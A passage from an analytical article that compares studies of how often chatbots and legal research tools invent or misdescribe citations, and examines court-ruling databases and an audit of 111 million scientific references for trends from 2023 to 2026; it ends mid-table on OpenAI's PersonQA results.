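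They searched Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' websites for every reference. They counted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched. A real article credited to the wrong journal counted as an error rather than an invention.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Invented | 55% | 18% |
| Invented, journal articles only | 73% | 18% |
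| Invented, book chapters only | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong details, as a share of real references | 43% | 24% |

The chapter figures are based on only 10 and 23 references. Across six earlier studies, nearly all in medicine, ChatGPT had invented 51% of 732 references. The rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, with the highest based on 18 references in geography.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave chatbots a narrower task in July 2023. For each of 11 published reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder tendons, they gave each chatbot the review's criteria and asked it for suitable trials. They counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 55 of 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 invented 34 of 119 (28.6%)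 and Bard invented 95 of 104 (91.3%, which the abstract gives as 91.4%). The abstract's total of 471 references includes 109 from the original reviews, so the chatbots supplied 362.

Bard's 91% rate does not apply to its telescope error, because by July Google had moved Bard from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, and because the advertisement had not asked for references. A medical exam is a closer comparison. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* tested six chatbots on Antwerp University's multiple-choice licensing exam and found hallucinations in 22% of Bard's answers, 15% of ChatGPT's and 7% of GPT-4's and Bing's. Asked about the risk of Down syndrome for a mother aged 40, Bard answered "about 1 in 100 (3%)". These rates measure false statements in short factual answers, although an exam question with four options still differs from a question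 about astronomy for a child.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

GPT-3.5 had a higher error rate in Walters and Wilder's test than in Chelli and colleagues' (55% against 40%), while GPT-4 had a lower one (18% against 29%). No single cause, such as a stricter scoring rule, can explain both differences, because they run in opposite directions.

The narrower topic should have made Chelli and colleagues' task harder, which fits GPT-4's result but not GPT-3.5's. Their scoring rule counts a reference as real if only one element is wrong, so a made-up title with a plausible author and year passes. This can't have helped GPT-3.5 much, because only one of its 84 "real" references had the wrong title. They also tried two versions of each prompt and kept the one that returned more references, which may have led to more guessing. OpenAI could have changed both models between April and July.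 The references also came from only 11 reviews, one of which supplied 22 of GPT-4's 119, so a single unlucky topic could shift the overall rate by several percentage points.

Both studies gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts, judged them by the same rule, and found a lower error rate for GPT-4. The gap was 37 percentage points in Walters and Wilder's study and 11 in Chelli and colleagues'. The 11-point gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p is about 0.06), even if every reference is treated as an independent trial.

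### Wrong answers about court decisions

The best replacement for *Mata* is a test in *Large Legal Fictions* by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024). They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four models who wrote each opinion, what its citation was and which earlier cases it cited. They ran more than 800,000 queries on dated versions of the models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and compared most of the answers with legal databases.

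GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was wrong 88% of the time. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives the top of the range as 82%. Every question started from a real case, and naming the wrong judge counted as much as making up a precedent, so these percentages are not rates of invented cases. The figures below are for appeals courts, the level of court that ChatGPT said had decided *Varghese*.

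| Wrong answers by task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 64.5% | 49.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Give the citation | 75.4% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Name a case the decision cites | 97.8% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Quote the decision | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Quote the decision, after three sample answers | 100.0% | 63.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The low error rates for OpenAI's models in the fourth row seem to come from refusals, which Dahl and colleagues count as non-errors. They report that refusals were rare overall, but GPT-3.5 almost certainly declined to quote on this task until the examples indicated that an answer was expected. It can hardly have quoted thousands of obscure decisions correctly and then got every one wrong after seeing examples.

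No database records what a case decided in a form that a program can check, so the team asked each model the same question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, since two conflicting answers can't both be true. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model may repeat the same mistake. Even so, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself about the central holding of 87 out of 100 appeals cases.

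Schwartz's prompts in *Mata* contained a false legal premise, as did one of Dahl and colleagues' tests. They asked the models when the Supreme Court had overruled each of 1,000 cases that it had never overruled. GPT-3.5 accepted the premise 82% of the time, GPT-4 53% and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 did so only 3% of the time, but mostly because it rejected premises of all kinds. In a companion test about judges' dissents, it often denied that real judges or cases existed. GPT-3.5's 82% comes closest to a measured rate for the error in Schwartz's conversation, though inventing a year is easier than inventing a judgment.

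Lawyers can also buy research tools that retrieve real decisions before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), published in a law journal in 2025, reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones that failed. They pasted the questions into three products and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. A fourth scorer, working from the written rules alone, agreed with the original scores on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

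Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Counting only complete answers, its hallucination rate was nearly half, and Lexis+ AI's was about a fifth.

Many of these errors were misdescriptions of real sources. Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, gave a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true here only in the narrow sense that the link led to a real case.

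Magesh and colleagues' test allows a sound comparison, because GPT-4 without retrieval answered the same questions as the three tools. It hallucinated more often than any of them. Subtracting 17% from Dahl and colleagues' 58% would not isolate the effect of retrieval, since the two studies used different questions and scoring. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and do not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday legal work.

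### Repeats on newer models

The closest repeat of Walters and Wilder's test is by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders, with a prompt modelled on the 2023 one and nearly the same rule for what counts as real. GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%, which is about where GPT-4 had been two years before. (They conclude that nearly two-thirds of the references were invented or inaccurate, but their counts come to 56%.)

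The GPT-4o test covered more specialised topics than the GPT-4 test and asked for at least 20 references instead of five, so the similar error rates don't necessarily mean two years without progress. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references for major depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. The sample is also small. Even if every reference is treated as independent, the data are consistent with GPT-4o's error rate being anywhere from 5 percentage points lower than GPT-4's to 9 points higher.

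*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports error rates from 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments from 2023 to 2025. The low end matches GPT-4o's rate on mental health and the high end matches Bard's on shoulder trials, so the range is not evidence that rates fell over time. GPT-4's rate was already below that range in April 2023, at 18%.

In law, the main newer test is *VLAIR*, which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published in October 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy, and three specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of practising lawyers scored 69%.

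The missing 20% can include marks lost for omissions, since scorers gave partial credit, so it is not a hallucination rate. The accuracy figures also cover only the questions that a product answered. The study did not test finding sources to support a particular argument, which is what Schwartz wanted. It also does not update Magesh and colleagues' results, because the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the field performs.

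Two studies checked references from the GPT-5 family. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) sent identical prompts to ten models in four academic fields and used a program to look up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5 to support its answers to 70 orthopaedic questions and checked 2,736 references by hand. It compared its result with an earlier one for GPT-4o mini by McCavitt and colleagues.

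| Older and newer model | Invented references | Same prompts? | Same scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Walters and Wilder) | 55%, 18% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Chelli and colleagues) | 40%, 29% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini (Naser) | 45%, 11% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 (Naser) | 49%, 57% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Linardon and colleagues, against 2023) | 18%, 20% | Similar, other topics | Nearly |
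| GPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-5 (Bernstein and colleagues, against McCavitt) | 7.9%, 7.1% | No | Similar |

Only the first four rows support a conclusion about the models themselves. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, and its lead over GPT-4o mini is the strongest evidence here that newer models can invent far fewer references. It gave 89% fewer unconfirmed references than GPT-4o mini, but also 26% fewer confirmed ones. Anthropic's small model got worse between versions.

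Naser's hallucination rates are probably too high. When another model searched the web for 75 references that the scoring program had labelled as hallucinated, it found eight. Naser also seems to count "probable" matches as hallucinated in the main results, although 71 of a sample of 75 were genuine. This affects the rates more than the comparison between models, because the same program scored all ten.

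GPT-4o mini appears twice in the table, at 45% and at 7.9%. Results for GPT-5 also vary widely. *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models in 40 research fields, reports 51% for GPT-5, compared with 7% for ChatGPT-5 in orthopaedics. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of neurocritical care, Grok-4, another reasoning model, invented 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 invented 27%. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest rate in that study, at about 8%. But in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, from November 2026, Grok was the most accurate chatbot, with 82 of 90 references valid, compared with 71 of 90 for ChatGPT.

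Some of the reasons are visible in the studies themselves:

- How many references the user asks for. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, no tool invented anything in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh place.
- What happens to doubtful cases. The researchers behind *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorted Claude Sonnet's references under ordinary prompting into 38% existing, 16% fabricated and 46% unresolved. Depending on where the unresolved ones go, the rate is 16% or 62%. When they checked 35 unresolved references from the whole study by hand, 16 were fabricated and four were real.
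- How specific the references are. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 references, but 34 were vague mentions of guidelines and only three were fully verifiable.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented. General chatbots still invent citations even with web search. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, from October 2026, every tool except OpenEvidence, a specialist medical service, returned invented citations.

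### How to compare an old model with a new one

A sound comparison would test both models together.

1. Reuse the old prompts word for word. Walters and Wilder published theirs with all 42 topics, and Dahl and colleagues put a test set online. Later models may have trained on these, so add new questions of the same kind and report the two sets separately.
2. Run an old model that is still available. Anyone can download Llama 2 or Galactica, although Galactica has had no post-training and needs its own citation markers. Dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 run only as long as OpenAI offers them. If a version has gone, its saved answers will do. Walters and Wilder published all 84 reviews and Dahl and colleagues their raw responses, so new scorers can grade them next to fresh ones.
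3. Run the current model with retrieval switched off and again with it on. Bernstein and colleagues left ChatGPT's web search at its default setting and could not tell when it had been used, so their 7% belongs to the product and not to the model alone.
4. Shuffle the answers, remove names and distinctive layout, and give each one to two scorers who don't know which model wrote it. Ask only for works published before the old model's training ended. Otherwise a reference from 2025 gives the newer model away.
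5. Fix the scoring rule in advance, with separate counts for invented references, misdescribed sources, wrong details and cases that nobody could resolve.
6. Report abstentions. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, researchers switched off web search and asked models about the details of a published expert consensus. GPT-5.2 gave confident figures for seven questions and got one right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined the questions about individual items. Counting only right answers would favour GPT-5.2, as it did o4-mini on SimpleQA.

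The test also has to be big enough. Suppose the old model is wrong 10% of the time and the new one 5%. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number of answers needed from each model is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

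For error rates of 10% and 5%, p̄ is 7.5% and the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)²/0.05², or about 434.4. Each model therefore needs to give 435 answers, and the scorers should expect to find about 44 errors from the old model and 22 from the new one.

This assumes independent answers. References from a single reply are not independent, because a model with little information about a topic tends to get several wrong together. With m references per reply and a correlation ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. ChatGPT-5 typically gave Bernstein and colleagues eight references per reply. If ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 1.7, and the test would need 740 references from 93 replies per model.

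Small differences take far more references to detect. Researchers would have to check about 6,000 independent references per model to tell GPT-4's 18% from GPT-4o's 20%, some 34 times as many as Linardon and colleagues had.

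## Invented citations found in courts and journals since 2023

Researchers can test how many references a chatbot invents, but those tests don't show how many invented references people go on to use. Two sources track that use. Damien Charlotin has kept a list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods since April 2025, and a team mostly from Cornell and Berkeley has audited 111 million references in scientific papers. Both found a steep rise up to 2025. Charlotin's list then shows a fall during 2026, which he attributes largely to better models.

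### How a case enters Charlotin's database

Charlotin teaches legal data analysis in Paris. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the database because he wanted to be sure that hallucinations "were actually an issue". He finds decisions through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. Each entry gives the court, the date of the ruling, who used the AI, the tool (if known), the type of error and the outcome.

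Charlotin's list includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on false material from an AI, and discussed this in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He leaves out fake citations that have no apparent connection with AI. The list also can't include fakes that a lawyer deleted before filing, that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed and ignored. Each entry is a decision, so *Mata v. Avianca* counts once even though it involved multiple invented cases.

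The entries seldom identify the tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 117 named a tool, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. "ChatGPT" can mean any version since 2022, so even a complete list would not reveal a particular model's error rate. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that Charlotin has not openly documented how he collects the data.

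### From 129 cases to 2,334

The first figure below for the running total comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and the later ones come from MPR News (2025), Bloomberg Government, Charlotin's own page, Vaquill and Robert.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | 1.9 |
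| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The December figure is probably a couple of weeks older than the article that printed it, since Social Science Space counted 719 cases in mid-December. About 90% of the decisions listed at that point dated from 2025.

Some of the surge in 2025 could have come from the search itself. Charlotin told NPR, in a story that MPR News published, that there had been very few cases before April 2025, but that is also the month in which he started looking. He has since had more than a year to find older rulings, though, and 2024 still looks almost empty. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these US figures from the database on 27 July 2026:

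| Year of ruling | US cases |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 37 |
| 2025 | 524 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 |

There were fourteen times as many cases in 2025 as in 2024. Late searching cannot explain so large a gap, so judges almost certainly did write many more of these decisions. Langham describes the trend as a "rapid acceleration of errors", which goes further than the figures do, because they count rulings, and rulings can increase for several reasons besides errors.

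### Five factors behind the count

An invented citation has to get through several stages before it can appear in the database. The number that do is

filings written with AI × citations in each × share invented × share not caught before filing × share that a judge notices and writes up

Only the third factor is the model's error rate. Suppose that use of AI grows 40-fold, the share of invented citations drops to a fifth, and judges become twice as likely to notice and write up a fake. The number of recorded fakes then changes by 40 × 1/5 × 2, which is a 16-fold rise. With made-up starting values, it looks like this:

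| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Citations in each | 10 | 10 |
| Share invented | 5% | 1% |
| Share not caught before filing | 50% | 50% |
| Share noticed and written up | 1% | 2% |
| Fakes that a judge writes up | 25 | 400 |

If each fake citation appeared in a separate filing, a database would list 25 cases in the earlier year and 400 in the later one, even though the model had become five times more reliable.

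In practice, a filing counts as one case even if it contains six fakes. In the earlier year, each citation has a 2.5% chance of being a fake that survives to filing, so if the errors are independent, 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, of filings with ten citations contain at least one. In the later year the chance is 0.5%, and the share of filings is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 5%. That share falls by a factor of 4.6, slightly less than the fivefold improvement in the model, so counting cases instead of citations would make the rise about 17-fold.

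Nobody has real values for most of these factors, including how many court filings people write with AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, provides the best evidence on the second and third factors. It tested eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the resulting 8,000 or so citations, roughly ten per document. The newer models cited more cases in each document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to check. GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase.

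So for people who used free chatbots, worse models may have contributed to the rise in 2025, along with longer lists of citations. The result doesn't cover paid tools or the models that most people used later in 2026.

The last two factors depend on people. Opposing lawyers have learned that they can recover their costs, so they have a good reason to look up every citation, and judges hear about a larger share of the invented ones. New court rules have the opposite effect by encouraging people to check before they file. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist.

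### The fall in 2026

Robert gives Charlotin's count for each quarter of 2026, apparently by date of ruling: 462 cases in the first, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. If the last figure runs to 23 November, the same pace would give about 200 cases for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem and that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

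The same five factors can also make the count fall. The number of cases dropped by 19% between the first quarter and the third. If people wrote 30% more filings with AI over those six months, the other four factors together would have had to shrink by 37%, so the improvement may have been larger than the count suggests. But that reduction could have come from lawyers checking more or judges writing up fewer fakes, just as well as from the models.

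Recent quarters are undercounted because some rulings are added to the database late. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. The database held 719 cases in mid-December 2025, so about 225 rulings from 2025 or before were added after that. Perhaps 90 of them date from the last two weeks of December, when Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day. The other 135 increased the mid-December total of 719 by almost a fifth.

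He is still adding old rulings. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November 2026, but only 117 rulings date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. If the third-quarter count also grows by a fifth, it will reach about 450, close to the first quarter's 462. The fourth-quarter count would need to more than double to reach that level.

Courts also take months to rule. In *Mata*, almost four months passed between the false filing and the sanctions order, and in *Flycatcher*, eight months passed between the lawyer's brief and the default judgment. A steady delay can't cause a drop, but it affects which models could have caused one. Many of the rulings from July to September 2026 must concern documents filed in late 2025 or early 2026. If better models explain the drop, they were the models available then, and Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement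 in the free ones. Models released in autumn 2026 can hardly have affected the figures yet.

Judges may also have stopped remarking on fakes. Charlotin's database requires more than a passing reference to them, so it misses invented cases that a judge ignores. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in July 2025 that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding erroneous AI citations, Bloomberg Government reported. Some of her colleagues may understandably let them pass, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

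Charlotin told the same reporter in December 2025 that keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much", but he kept adding about five cases a day until early October 2026, so fatigue doesn't explain the third quarter. The slower pace since then could be due to fewer rulings or less searching.

Late additions could erase the small drop from the first quarter to the third. The drop in the fourth is probably too big for that, so a real decline in rulings by the end of 2026 is likely. How much of that decline is due to the models is unknown.

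### Fewer invented cases, more misdescribed ones?

A Law.com report of 16 November 2026, to which Robert links, suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. Misdescribed cases are the main candidate. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the filers similarly deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill.

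Better checking would cause this shift even if the models' mix of errors never changed. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, most of them real appeal briefs from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases and the web.

| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% |
| Citation that belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
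| Real case, wrong description | 84.0% |
| Real case, wrong quotation | 82.6% |
| Real case, wrong page number | 18.2% |

At those rates, checking a draft with ten invented cases and ten misdescribed ones would remove all the invented cases and leave one or two of the misdescriptions. Lawyers who check by hand are also more likely to miss a misdescribed case than an invented one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misdescribed case passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a decision is still good law, and may look relevant to someone who skims it.

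Judges and opponents are also less likely to notice such errors, for the same reason. If court filings began to misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, Charlotin's total would fall even though just as many filings misled the court. His entries distinguish the types of error, so someone could test this by comparing the mix in 2025 and 2026, though only among errors that a judge caught.

### How complete are the lists?

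In early June 2026, the UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's US cases with those in the two main legal databases, whose editors put a warning on any decision that discusses suspected AI citations.

| | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three totals for federal courts are within about 10% of one another, which would be surprising if each collection included only a small, haphazard share of the rulings. For state courts, Charlotin has more than twice as many cases as Westlaw. State courts hear far more lawsuits than federal courts but supply only a third of his US cases, so most of the missing rulings are probably from state courts.

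The totals don't show how many cases are missing, because the library did not report how many cases appear in all three collections. If 90% of Westlaw's federal cases were also in Charlotin's list, that would suggest he has found about 90% of the federal rulings and that there are about 800 in all. Even a perfect match would cover only the invented citations that led to a ruling. The librarian who made the comparison noted that we see only the instances "when someone got caught" and the court reported it.

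People without lawyers account for most of the US entries, and their share has hardly changed. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants (58%) and 114 involving lawyers. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 self-represented litigants among 1,492 entries (59%). Both groups had grown about fivefold, which is evidence against any explanation of the rise that applies to only one group, such as law firms buying unreliable research tools.

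Nobody knows how many self-represented litigants or lawyers use AI, so the 59% doesn't show that self-represented litigants make this mistake more often than lawyers. Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the law firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small firms may check citations less or have less money for legal databases, but there are also many of them.

The British figures seem to contradict the fall. In February 2025 the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases, and that August his chambers, Doughty Street, published his list of 12. The total reached 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Between those two dates the list grew by about 13 entries a month, compared with five a month over the previous year.

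But Lee adds a decision to this total when he finds it, which can be long after the court issued it. Readers also send him cases, so the total will grow faster if the tracker becomes more popular. He includes suspected and disputed errors as well. He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers, including unrepresented companies and lawyers representing themselves.

Lee expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but writes that he "was proved wrong". Charlotin credits better technology with the decline. Both could be right about the technology, since a model can invent fewer cases per document while people use it to write many more documents.

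### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhenyue Zhao, Yihe Wang and four colleagues, avoids most of these difficulties. The team took every reference in four large collections of research and tried to find the work it cited, rather than collecting fakes that somebody had already caught. Three of the collections consist of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

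| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

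The search had four steps:

1. The team extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, went through the rest and removed items that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
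4. They looked up what remained in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Scholar had a clear record of it, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

These rules are lenient. A real title with the wrong authors or journal passes, and so may an invented title that several papers have copied from one another. The audit also doesn't cover misdescribed papers, which the team thinks are more common than invented ones.

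A reference can fail all four steps without being an AI's invention. People misspelled titles and cited obscure reports long before ChatGPT, and any automatic search misses some real works. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that went unmatched in papers from 2020 to late 2022, when it was fairly stable, and subtracted it from the share in later months. If 1% of references had failed before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed in some later month, they would put the invented share at 0.4%. The method estimates how many more references went unmatched than human error and faulty matching would have produced, so it cannot show that a particular reference is fake.

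The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from the middle of 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers had started using chatbots to polish their prose much earlier, so the team suggests that the later rise came from AI search and research assistants that supply citations automatically. Retrieval should reduce the number of invented citations, but these tools may also have led people to let a machine choose their references.

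### One reference in 325

The team estimated that there were 3,353 invented references in arXiv, 478 in bioRxiv, 767 in SSRN and 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025, a total of 12,738. Their arXiv data end that month. They estimated 146,932 for all of 2025 by assuming that the trends continued to December.

Dividing 146,932 by 111 million, which gives 0.13%, doesn't produce a valid rate of invented citations, because the first figure covers a single year and the 111 million references come from papers published since 2020. The estimate for PubMed Central also describes the whole collection, while the 111 million includes only a tenth of it.

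The August figures give a sound rate. Dividing each collection's number of invented references by its rate recovers the number of references that month. For arXiv that is 3,353/0.0039, or about 860,000. The same sum gives 228,000 for bioRxiv, 40,000 for SSRN and 3 million for PubMed Central, which makes 4.14 million in all. So the combined rate is

12,738/4,140,000 = 0.31%

or one reference in about 325. SSRN's much higher rate barely affects this because it supplied only 1% of the references.

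The papers in the audit have 44 references on average. If the fakes were scattered at random, about one paper in eight would contain at least one. The team found that most affected papers have only a few fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the fakes therefore seem to come from ordinary authors who trusted a few bad suggestions rather than from a small group submitting wholly fabricated work.

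Delays in cataloguing could account for part of the upward trend in unmatched references. A paper written in 2025 cites works from 2024 and 2025, which catalogues may not have added yet, whereas works cited in 2020 have had years to appear. The search in Google Scholar should have reduced this effect. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because papers whose wording suggests heavy use of AI contain more unmatched references than others do. The same pattern holds across arXiv's subfields, with a correlation of 0.44.

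### Who cites them, and who catches them

Authors who cite non-existent works tend to be newcomers. On arXiv, the senior authors on their papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a matched comparison group, but had nearly caught up by 2025. People with little knowledge of a field are less likely to recognise an invented title. If AI allows more of them to write papers, a larger share of invented citations will go unnoticed even if the models don't change.

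When an invented reference names a real scientist, that scientist tends to be prominent, with 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. Galactica's citations were similarly skewed toward heavily cited work. In 2022, Michael Black predicted that later papers would copy such false citations, and this seems to be happening. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but nobody can find.

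Publishing the names of fake citations could have a similar effect in law. Lee recounts that a British tribunal decided not to name the suspected fakes in its ruling, in case AI systems picked them up and cited them again.

Editors and moderators catch few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who were looking for other faults. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their final versions in journals, and 85% of the references it had judged to be hallucinated were still there.

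These percentages are rare measurements of the share of fake citations that get past the people who are supposed to check them. The court lists don't include this share, and it is unknown for judges and opposing lawyers. It may well be lower for them, because a lawyer is paid to find fault with the other side's citations and a peer reviewer usually isn't.

### A better trend, but still not a model's error rate

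The audit is better evidence of a trend than Charlotin's list. It measures fakes as a share of a known total, so a doubling of the number of papers does not by itself raise the rate. It also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fake, complaining about it or writing a ruling. The team applied one procedure to every year at once, including years before ChatGPT, whereas Charlotin began his search when the rise was already under way, and cases from recent quarters are still being added to his list. He could measure the trend in courts the same way if he could take a random sample of filings from each year since 2020 and look up every case they cite.

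The audit still can't reveal how often a model invents a reference, because authors chose most of the 4.14 million references in some other way and removed some of the fakes. The published rate is roughly

share of references supplied by AI × share of those invented × share that the authors failed to remove

and very different models can produce the same result. Suppose AI supplied 3% of the references, invented 20% of them, and authors missed half the inventions. The published rate would be 0.3%. It would also be 0.3% if AI supplied 30% of the references and invented only 2%. The first model is about as unreliable as GPT-4 was in Walters and Wilder's test of April 2023, and the second is ten times better.

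*LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that invented citations kept rising "despite concurrent advances in reasoning models" and in retrieval. The rise is a good reason for journals to start checking references automatically, but it is weak evidence that the advances failed, because the published rate could rise for a time if use grew faster than the models improved. The arXiv data also end in August 2025, before court rulings began to decline, so they can't show whether invented references in science have started to fall as well.

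## How often reasoning models confabulate

Court rulings and published references can't show how often a model is wrong, so the evidence on reasoning models has to come from tests with a known number of questions. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It reported in their system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that on one such test both gave false answers far more often than its earlier reasoning model, o1.

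The test was PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about publicly known facts concerning people.

| PersonQA, April 2025 | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
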